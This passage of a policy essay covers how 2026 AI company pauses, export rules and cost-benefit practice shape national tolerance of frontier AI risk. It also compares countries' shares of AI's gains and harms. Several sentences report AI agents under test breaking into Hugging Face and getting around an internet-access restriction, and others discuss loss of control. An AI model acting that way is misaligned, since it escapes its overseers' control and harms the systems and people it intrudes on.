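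In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how fast customers can move. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not identify users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Chinese technology, and a Japanese company advertised its own as free of "the risk of export controls". The US government later reversed its ban on Fable 5.

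Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the ban. The ban may have affected when the models were announced, but nobody can train such models in a day, so the episode is evidence that customers had alternatives, not that development moved abroad. They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That growth began long before the ban. The order was also unusual because it discriminated against foreigners, which gave them good reason to look for a supplier that would not cut them off. A safety rule that treated all customers alike might push fewer of them away.

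### The record of 2026

Most of the restraint on frontier AI in 2026 came from companies rather than governments. A company that pauses alone can lose ground to a domestic competitor with access to the same chips and engineers, while a national law would bind both. The year's events therefore probably overstate how much AI development a national restriction would shift abroad.

In February, Anthropic moved away from unilateral restraint by dropping its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy applies the leakage argument to a single company, since a pause by a company that is not ahead would not hold back the frontier.

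Events in the summer supported the opposite view. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), written on 19 August, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, although no formal agreement obliged anyone to slow down. Anthropic said it had paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks, but other rivals kept releasing models that month, including Grok 4.6 from Elon Musk's company xAI and an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it does not seem to have lost its position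 by pausing.

The slogan of the autumn came from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Amodei linked to in his September essay. He proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to only the first step, which is also the least likely to push AI development elsewhere, because evaluators take up little of a company's time and computing power.

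The replies were a small test of whether restraint spreads. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. President Trump, however, answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and later in the month he said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. In Alberto's account, China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. One company's commitment, which required little of it, had led its main rival to make a matching one within days, but it had not persuaded either of the governments whose agreement matters most.

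On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his evaluators. It could reduce leakage between the companies that signed it, but each has only the others' promises to rely on.

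OpenAI had meanwhile paused again, stopping the tool-using training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September. Reuters reported at the end of the month that OpenAI had also shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the debate, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's pause did not lead the others to stop, but these releases don't show that the others sped up because of it, since companies decide on such releases and train the models months in advance.

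Anthropic then unilaterally put off pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, which would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety work and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the lost time.

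A six-week pause is short compared with the American lead over China but long compared with the gaps between American companies. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down, six weeks would use up about 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. It could use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. A law that applied to every American developer would leave the gaps between them unchanged and put only the lead over China at risk.

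Amodei asks for such a law. Among other things, he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic already waits 14 days. He would also let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, OpenAI argues that without common rules careful companies will lose to reckless ones, but does not say what governments should do to companies that break the rules.

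If developers felt no pressure to take more risk than they would like, they would have little reason to ask for limits that also bind themselves, so the two companies' requests are some evidence that the race is real. The evidence is not conclusive, because rules can also protect established companies. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it, and critics gained new material in October 2026, when a draft bill the company was promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry.

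Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes slowing AI development, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. Competition law is also an obstacle to private agreements, because companies that agree to slow down may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such coordination would be lawful. A government could remove that obstacle by imposing a limit itself, even if no other country agreed to do the same.

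## Which countries gain from frontier AI and which bear its risks

The extra risk a national regulator accepts depends on *g*/*s*, the ratio of its country's share of the gains to its share of the harm. The earlier illustration used 40% for *g* and 4% for *s*. Data on computing power, revenue and population can replace those guesses with ranges, though wide ones.

### Where the industry is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 500 large AI computing systems. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%, while the European Union had about one-seventeenth of the American total. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so one newly discovered system could shift the shares noticeably. But a later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records, is similar.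 It puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their estimates for China as lower bounds because the country discloses little about its systems. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner rather than location, puts Chinese companies' share of the leading AI chips at just over 5%.

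Model development is about as concentrated. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record. In a chart Dror Poleg made from Epoch's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power behind recent frontier models.

Investment is also largely American. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies hope to recover this money, so their spending shows where they expect gains, not how large the gains are. Some of the money also leaves the country, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

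Revenue is the most lopsided measure. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic use different accounting rules. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its cut.

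### What the host state keeps

Host governments do not yet collect much tax on frontier developers' profits, because those profits are small. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The established technology companies are profitable, but they are investing more cash than they bring in. Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*.

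For now, the host's tax revenue comes more from engineers' salaries, construction work and the profits of suppliers such as Nvidia. Data centres employ many people during construction and far fewer afterwards. AI may also destroy jobs wherever employers adopt it, at home or abroad.

Military use could matter more to a government than taxes. A military advantage is a gain for the host but a loss for its rivals, so it adds little or nothing to the world's total. Suppose a system brings $1 trillion in civilian gains to the world, including $0.4 trillion to the host. It also brings a military advantage that the host values at $0.3 trillion and an equal loss to its rivals. The world's gain is still $1 trillion, but the host now counts a gain of $0.7 trillion, so its share of the world's gain rises from 40% to 70%. For a government that cares mostly about military power, this share can exceed 100%.

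### What users abroad gain

Users abroad gain from AI even when the seller is American, because people rarely buy something unless it is worth more to them than its price. More than a third of Anthropic's 2025 sales came from outside the United States, according to Reuters. The news site ForkLog reports that 19 of the 23 most profitable Chinese AI applications earned most of their revenue abroad.

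Many Chinese models are free to download, so their users abroad may pay the developer nothing. In *China AI System #4*, Liao estimates that foreigners use Chinese open models about three times as much as people in mainland China do. Liao gets this rough estimate by taking these models' share of all AI text traffic, about 20%, and subtracting mainland China's entire share, about 5%. Liao also doubts that developers profit in proportion to use, since a different company may run the model and bill the customer.

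Countries can also lose access to frontier AI. Blomquist and colleagues warn that American limits on the transfer of AI technology could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Such a division would increase the host country's share of the gains.

These figures can be combined by splitting the value of AI between sellers and users. Let *k* be the sellers' part, which includes what their staff, investors, suppliers and tax authorities receive. If a country gets a fraction *h* of the sellers' part and *u* of the users' part, then

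*g* = *k* × *h* + (1 − *k*) × *u*.

The value of *k* is hard to measure because nobody records what users would have been willing to pay, so the table uses a range of 10% to 50%. Brazil, which has about 2.6% of the world's people and 2% of its output, represents countries without a frontier developer. The ranges are rough judgments and leave out military advantage.

| Country | Share of sellers' part (*h*) | Share of users' part (*u*) | Gain share (*g*) |
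|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70–90% | 25–65% | 30–78% |
| China | 5–15% | 5–17% | 5–17% |
| Brazil | about 0 | 1–2% | 0.5–1.8% |

For the United States, *h* ranges from its share of computing power to its share of the revenue above. The low value of *u* is roughly the US share of world output, and the high value is close to the US share of Anthropic's sales. The US share of the gains is therefore uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much of AI's value goes to users or where those users are.

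### Who bears each kind of harm

For an engineered pandemic, a reasonable starting point is to assume that people in all countries are equally exposed, with somewhat higher losses in poor countries, where health systems are weaker. Rich countries could buy vaccines and hospital equipment first, but Covid-19 suggests that wealth may offer limited protection. The disease killed over a million Americans, out of about 7 million deaths worldwide by official counts and about 15 million to nearly 30 million by estimates that include unreported deaths. The United States, with 4% of the world's people, therefore had somewhere between 4% and 16% of the deaths. Early access to vaccines might matter more in a much deadlier pandemic.

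Cyberattacks do the most damage where banks, hospitals and power grids depend on networks, so the loss in dollars roughly follows economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and, according to Stanford HAI, has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. An attack that stopped chip production would hit China harder than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply.

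Dollar losses understate the harm to poorer countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that private insurers cope best with harms that have clear victims and measurable costs. In larger disasters, governments usually have to cover what insurers cannot. Where insurance markets, courts and public finances are weak, victims may get nothing, so the same loss does more lasting damage.

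Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they cannot stop it. If the result killed nearly everyone, all countries would be almost equally exposed. Less extreme failures would probably start in the developer's network or among its customers, and the host country would bear more of the damage.

Of these hazards, a concentration of power in one state would harm countries most unequally. If the United States or China used AI to dominate other countries, its own citizens might bear almost none of the harm, and its officials could count as a gain what the other's officials would regard as a catastrophe. But a small group could also use AI to seize power within the host country, whose own citizens would then be the first victims. A regulator that trusts its government is likely to overlook this possibility.

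The next table gives rough harm shares, counting every death equally and measuring cyber damage in dollars.

| Hazard | United States | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 3–6% | 12–20% | 2–4% |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 20–30% | 15–20% | 1–3% |
| Loss of control that kills nearly everyone | 4% | 17% | 2.6% |
| American domination of other states | near 0 | 18% or more | about 3% |

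### The gap for three countries

A country's overall share of the harm depends on which hazards dominate. In the table below, the American share ranges from 3% if pandemics and loss of control are the main danger to 25% if cyberattacks are. The last column assumes, as before, that a world regulator would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| Country | Gain share | Harm share | *g*/*s* | Highest probability the country accepts |
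|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30–78% | 3–25% | 1.2–26 | 1.2–26% |
| China | 5–17% | 12–25% | 0.2–1.4 | 0.2–1.4% |
| Brazil | 0.5–1.8% | 2–4% | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–0.9% |

The lowest ratio in each row combines the lowest gain share with the highest harm share, and the highest ratio combines the highest gain share with the lowest harm share, so the true ratio probably lies well inside each range. Even at the ends of these ranges, the United States is laxer than a world regulator and Brazil is stricter. For a catastrophe that kills people everywhere at the same rate, the American ratio is between 7.5 and 19.5, a range that includes the tenfold gap used earlier.

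Part of that gap comes from measuring gains in dollars while counting deaths equally. Average income outside the United States is about one-eighth of the American level. If a dollar is worth eight times as much to people abroad, the American share of gains falls to between 5% and 31%, and the ratio of that share to the American share of harm falls to between 1.3 and 7.7. If gains are instead kept in dollars and lives are valued in line with income, the United States bears about 23% of the harm, as calculated earlier, and the ratio is between 1.3 and 3.4. Either adjustment shrinks the gap a great deal, but a critic would object that the second treats the deaths of poor people as a smaller loss.

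On these figures, China gets a larger share of the gains from AI than of the harm only under the most favourable assumptions, although the central argument assumes that host countries do. China has about 17% of the world's people and about the same share of its output, so its share of the harm hardly depends on how one values lives. Because China is so large, even if it received all the gains, its share of them would be only about 6 times its share of the harm from a catastrophe that struck everyone equally, whereas the American ratio could reach 25.

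China's government may not be cautious despite the country's low ratio. Chinese officials may think the danger is small, value military strength more than these figures allow, or expect a much larger share of the gains in future. If China's share of the gains rose to 34%, its government would accept twice the risk that a world regulator would. Still, China's current ratio suggests that Beijing has reason to want limits on American developers for its own people's sake, apart from wanting to catch up.

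An agreement between the two hosts would remove much of the distortion even if neither gave any weight to other countries. Together they receive between 47% and 83% of the gains and have about 21% of the world's people. For a regulator acting for both and counting every death equally, the ratio of their share of the gains to their share of the population would be between 2.2 and 4.

### If a worldwide catastrophe is improbable

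Some people who work on AI consider any worldwide catastrophe very unlikely. On this view *g*/*s* is unchanged, but it may not affect which systems are approved. With the earlier limits of 1% for a world regulator and 10% for the American one, both would approve a system whose true risk is 0.1%. They disagree only about systems whose risk falls between the two limits, and a sceptic thinks there are few or none.

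Sceptics can still expect AI to cause serious ordinary harm, such as fraud, bad medical advice and attacks on companies. Most of this falls on the people who use AI or deal with those who do. If a country's share of the harm equals its share of users' benefits, the American ratio of benefit share to harm share is about 1.2 at both the low end of the range (0.295/0.25) and the high end (0.775/0.65). An accident confined to the developer's surroundings would push the ratio below 1, because the host country would bear most of the damage. On the sceptics' assumptions, indifference to foreigners is therefore a minor cause of any errors in national regulation.

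Even a small chance of catastrophe can change that conclusion. Suppose a system is expected to cause $200 billion of ordinary harm worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States. A 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe adds $100 billion of expected harm, of which the United States bears only $4 billion. The American share of total expected harm falls from 25% to 18%, and the lower ratio rises from 1.2 to about 1.6. Dismissing the gap therefore requires confidence that the probability of catastrophe is well below one in a thousand.

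### What states without developers can do

Most people live in countries that host no frontier developer, and their governments have little say over the most dangerous decisions. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the divide between states that develop frontier AI and states that mainly use it has left cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers.

Other governments can still reduce their losses from a disaster, whoever causes it, through disease surveillance, vaccine stocks and well-protected power grids. These defences cost money, and the countries that need them most have the least to spend. Vaccines and surveillance can also help neighbours by slowing an outbreak.

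Domestic courts offer limited help. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not go ahead, but the case would have raised the question of which country's courts and laws applied. Tran also imagines a company in South East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local government can pursue the company, but the law on what the American developer owes is unsettled.

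Countries that import AI have more influence when they act together. Losing one small market would barely reduce a developer's revenue, but foreign customers as a group provided more than a third of Anthropic's sales in 2025. A bloc of importing countries could demand outside safety tests as a condition of sale. If the developer refused, the members would lose some of the benefits of AI, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

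A few countries control technology that AI developers need. Taiwan hosts the chipmaker TSMC, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Neither government can use this power freely, because Taiwan relies on American support for its defence and the United States has its own hold over the chip industry. Other countries are building their own computing capacity, but they also depend on the United States. Pilz and colleagues list projects in France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most of them much smaller than the leading American systems, and note that Washington could cut off their chips if they threatened the American lead.

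## How cost-benefit rules have counted harm abroad

The claim that host governments accept too much risk assumes that they leave out, or heavily discount, harm to people abroad. American agencies have written instructions on how to count such harm, and figures from climate policy show how they applied them. The record only partly supports the assumption. Some governments have counted foreign harm in full, although the United States has usually justified doing so by appealing to its own interests.

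### What goes into the analysis

In a regulatory cost-benefit analysis, an agency forecasts what would happen with and without a proposed rule. It puts a money value on as many of the differences as it can, discounts future ones, and compares the total with the results of alternative rules. A 1993 executive order requires this for the most important federal rules, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the results. The analysis informs the decision but does not always settle it, since some statutes forbid agencies to weigh costs at all.

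Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's instructions to agencies, the analysis should focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States", and any effects abroad that an agency evaluates should be reported separately. Foreign harm can therefore appear in the analysis but not in its main result. For the $10 billion AI safety rule discussed earlier, the main analysis would show a net loss of $8.7 billion, with the much larger benefits to foreigners in a separate table.

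Agencies did not apply this consistently. *Explanation and Response to Public Input* (OMB 2023) acknowledges that agencies had long counted some effects on foreigners and left out others without adequate explanation. In trade analyses, for example, OMB had long accepted global estimates of a rule's costs. Foreign shareholders also bear part of the costs that fall on American companies. If foreigners own a fifth of a company and a rule costs its owners $10 billion, Americans lose only $8 billion, but an analysis that counts the full cost will show $10 billion.

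A regulator that counts the costs its rules impose on foreigners, but not the safety those rules give them, will be laxer than one that ignores foreigners altogether. If analysts in the earlier example's host country counted all the world's gains but only their own country's 4% of the harm, they would accept a chance of catastrophe as high as 25%, up from 10%.

### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

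OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final version on 9 November, after 4,498 public comments and a review by nine outside experts. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, the draft kept Americans as the focus of the main analysis "in many circumstances". But it also described four situations in which agencies could include effects on foreigners living abroad:

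- The foreign effects are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to measure.
- They are a stand-in for national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- Regulating a cross-border externality by its worldwide effects may induce other countries to do the same, or to keep up what they already do.
- Legal obligations require or support a worldwide calculation.

An agency that counted worldwide effects would normally also report the effects on Americans separately. The first three situations depend on American interests and the fourth on law, so an agency could follow the guidance without deciding whether foreigners have a moral claim on the government. A rule on frontier AI could have qualified under the third.

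The revision's new scope governed most final rules for only six weeks. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. Some accounts date its withdrawal to January 2025 and others to February, because it took two steps. On 31 January, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), an order stating that the director of OMB "shall revoke" the 2023 Circular and "shall reinstate" the one from 2003. OMB did so in memorandum M-25-15 on 12 February.

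### The price of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the future damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. Analysts model how much an extra ton warms the planet, estimate the resulting losses year by year, and discount them to the present. A ton has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so most of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States falls on other countries. An agency that values emissions must therefore decide whether to count losses in other countries.

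American agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Obama administration counted damage worldwide, and its working group estimated the American share at 7% to 23%. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States. The table gives rounded values for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2018 or 2020 dollars.

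| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| Trump, first term | United States | 3% | $7 |
| Trump, first term | United States | 7% | $1 |
| Biden, from 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, from 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, second term | None by default | None | No official figure |

The change of scope alone cut the value to about a seventh. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut it again by about the same factor. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the value from $51 to $190 by using a lower discount rate and newer studies of climate damage, without changing the scope. A government can therefore count everyone's losses equally and still value future losses at almost nothing if it discounts the future heavily.

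The Clean Power Plan, EPA's 2015 rule to limit carbon dioxide from power stations, shows how excluding harm abroad can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. EPA expected the rule to cost $8.4 billion in 2030 and prevent about $20 billion in climate damage. When the agency proposed repealing the rule in 2017, it counted only damage within the United States. At the same 3% discount rate, the climate benefit fell below $3 billion, well short of what was needed to justify the rule on climate grounds alone.

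However, EPA had also expected cleaner air to bring Americans health benefits of $14 billion to $34 billion. Those benefits would have let the rule pass a purely domestic test, though EPA's 2017 analysis also included calculations that counted fewer of them. Local side benefits can therefore lead a selfish government to take precautions that also protect foreigners. A rule against AI catastrophe would have such benefits only if it also reduced ordinary harm at home, such as fraud or cyberattacks.

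### Country by country

The American share of the damage is uncertain. Ricke, Drouet and colleagues (2018), in *Country-level social cost of carbon*, estimated each country's losses from an extra ton of carbon dioxide and added them up to get a world median of $417. India had the largest national cost, at $86, followed by the United States at $48 and Saudi Arabia at $47, while China's was $24. The plausible range for the United States was $1 to $118.

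These figures show a mismatch that also matters for AI, between a country's share of the activity that causes harm and its share of the harm. China emits more than a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide but bears about 6% of the estimated damage, so a Chinese regulator who counted only domestic losses would leave out about 94% of the harm from each ton. The model estimated negative costs for some cold countries, including Canada and Russia, meaning that they would gain from warming. The $48 for the United States is close to the Obama administration's figure for the whole world. If Ricke and colleagues are right about the damage, a US government that cared only about Americans would have good reason to cut emissions, much as Shulman and Thornley argue that it has good reason to prevent catastrophes.

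### Should the main figure be domestic?

The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi made the best-known case for a domestic scope in 2016. They argued that American regulatory law mainly serves people in the United States, and that the government does not count foreigners equally in most other policies. They said that counting them equally everywhere would change the government's priorities enormously, so they saw no good reason to do it for climate alone. Viscusi repeated part of this argument as one of OMB's reviewers, saying that estimates of effects on foreigners abroad should be optional and supplementary.

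In *Advice on Guidance* (2025), another reviewer, the economist Glenn Blomquist, also wanted the main analysis to cover Americans within the country's borders. (He is not the Blomquist who co-wrote the Oxford Martin report on AI safety.) He accepted that Americans might pay something to adopt a worldwide value if doing so made international agreements more likely, but thought the amount should reflect how uncertain negotiation and compliance are.

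Some critics objected on practical grounds that foreigners receive the benefits of American rules but pay little or none of the cost. OMB replied that American decisions can also harm foreigners. A decision that increases emissions does serious harm to people abroad, who have no more say in it than in a rule that helps them. The same is true when a government permits a dangerous AI system, so the term "foreign benefits" can mislead.

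### Counting global harm to get others to act

Supporters of a worldwide figure can argue for it without appealing to concern for foreigners. In 2018, the Yale economist Matthew Kotchen set out the theory that a government serving only its own people may do best to use a value above its domestic one if its choice influences what other countries do.

Suppose a ton does *V* of damage to the world, of which a share *s* falls on Americans. If each ton cut in the United States leads other countries to cut *r* more tons, the benefit to Americans of the first cut is

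*s* × *V* × (1 + *r*).

If other countries cut *r* tons for each ton the United States cuts, the combined domestic benefit equals the worldwide value *V* of one ton when *r* = 1/*s* − 1, where *s* is the domestic share of *V*. With a domestic value of $7 and a worldwide value of $50, other countries would have to cut about six tons for each American ton. Trevor Houser and Kate Larsen of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated in 2021 that other countries had pledged to cut between 6.1 and 6.8 tons for every ton the United States had pledged.

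Other countries might have made many of those pledges anyway, which weakens that match as evidence. If American action caused only a third of them, *r* is about 2 and the value to Americans is about $21, which is three times the domestic figure but less than half the worldwide one. Business groups told OMB that countries rarely respond to one another in this way because they have an incentive to free-ride. Another group of commenters wanted agencies to count only cuts made under binding agreements. OMB answered that agencies should judge in each case whether reciprocity or free-riding is more likely, and should forecast foreign governments' policies by the same standards of evidence they use for those of American states.

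The potential gain from other countries matching American cuts is smaller for AI than for climate, because few countries create the danger. Emissions come from every country, so a full response multiplies the benefit to Americans about sevenfold. If only the United States and China were developing frontier AI and China matched every American cut in risk, the benefit to Americans would double. In the earlier example, the host country would value a one-percentage-point cut in the probability of catastrophe at $80 billion instead of $40 billion. But a matching response may be more likely than in climate policy, since only two countries would have to agree.

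### Legal authority

Whether agencies may lawfully count foreign effects depends on each statute, according to legal scholars such as Arden Rowell. Some commenters told OMB that the 2023 guidance exceeded agencies' powers or raised constitutional problems. OMB replied that the law may limit what an agency can consider when it sets a standard without limiting what it can disclose in its analysis. It left the remaining cases to be argued one by one.

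Courts have mostly let agencies use worldwide figures. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld an Energy Department standard for commercial refrigerators, rejecting the manufacturers' objection that the department had compared worldwide climate benefits with national costs. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of limits on methane leaks from public land, partly because the government had relied on a domestic-only estimate of methane damage. These rulings allow agencies to count foreign harm and make dropping it without a good explanation risky, but they do not create a general duty to count it.

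### Britain and Canada

The British Treasury's guide to appraising policy, the Green Book, started from a similar position. Under its 2003 edition, officials were to separately measure significant effects on people outside the United Kingdom, and a proposal was generally not to go ahead if it left the country worse off, even if the world as a whole would gain.

Since 2009, British officials have valued a ton of carbon at the cost per ton of the most expensive cut needed to meet the national emissions target. This means they do not have to estimate whom the damage affects or choose between counting domestic and worldwide damage. In the 2021 figures, the central value was £241 for a ton emitted in 2020. Concern for people abroad enters through the target, which Parliament set.

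Canada's regulatory analyses generally focus on Canadians, but the government makes an exception for greenhouse gases. In 2023 it adopted an estimate of worldwide harm, based on EPA's work, of about C$250 for a ton emitted in 2020. This is stronger evidence than the American case against the assumption that countries consider only their own interests, because Ricke and colleagues' estimates imply that a domestic-only figure for Canada would be negative, and its analysts would have to count extra emissions as a benefit.

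### The position in 2026

The 2003 Circular is in force again, and the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no later change through 24 June 2026. For climate, the administration has gone well beyond restoring the old scope. In a January 2025 order, Trump disbanded the working group that produced the official estimates and withdrew its figures. The order also made it policy that agencies report a rule's global effects "separately from its domestic costs and benefits" (Federal Register, 2025).

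In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, then told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it. They were to look only at domestic effects unless the law demanded more, and even agencies that had to count tons to satisfy a court were not to put a money value on them. He thought the uncertainties were too great, and the first he listed was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The guidance revoked the $190 figure, according to Chemnick (2025) in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped develop the measure, told Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

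Clark's argument from uncertainty would be even more damaging to rules on AI catastrophe. The chance of such a catastrophe is far less certain than the damage from carbon dioxide, so an agency that refused to value uncertain harm would leave out even the harm to Americans. Its analysis would then include a safety rule's compliance costs but none of its benefit, whereas an analysis limited to domestic harm would still count the domestic share.

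No American agency appears to have published a full cost-benefit analysis of a safety rule for frontier AI. The Commerce Department came closest in September 2024, when it proposed that developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests. It estimated how long companies would spend on the reports but put no monetary value on the harm the reports might prevent. The European Commission assessed the likely effects of its AI Act in 2021, but legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after that assessment.

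Under the Federal Register text of the January 2025 order, an ordinary American agency issuing such a rule today would also have to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal and offset the new rule's costs. The offset depends only on costs, so larger benefits, at home or abroad, do not reduce it. Rules that concern national security or foreign affairs are exempt, and the government could probably place some frontier AI rules in that category. Neither the Circular nor the order binds legislatures when they write laws.

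## Whose harms frontier AI laws count

Legislatures in the United States, Europe and Asia passed laws on frontier AI between 2024 and 2026. The laws' definitions of harm give some indication of whether lawmakers considered only their own public. The American state laws are the easiest to check because they define catastrophe in casualties and dollars.

### The definition the American states share

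California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

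- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition does not mention territory, residence or nationality, so on a literal reading 51 deaths in Nairobi count the same as 51 deaths in Los Angeles.

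The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, uses the same definition almost word for word. So does the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a "common state-level regulatory model". All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations and put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

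A state that cared only about its own residents would have little reason to adopt such a broad definition. Californians are about 0.5% of the world's people, so they would bear about the same share of the harm from a catastrophe that struck everyone equally. If California received 10% of the world's gains from frontier AI, a regulator counting only Californians would accept a probability of catastrophe 20 times as high as a world regulator would.

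Legislators may not have intended to protect foreigners, however. The thresholds separate catastrophes from ordinary accidents, and the drafters may never have considered where the victims would live. The definition also determines only what developers must study and report. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, but it writes the plan itself and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore include every foreign death in its assessment, publish a summary and still release the model, as long as its framework allowed this.

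### A billion dollars in different places

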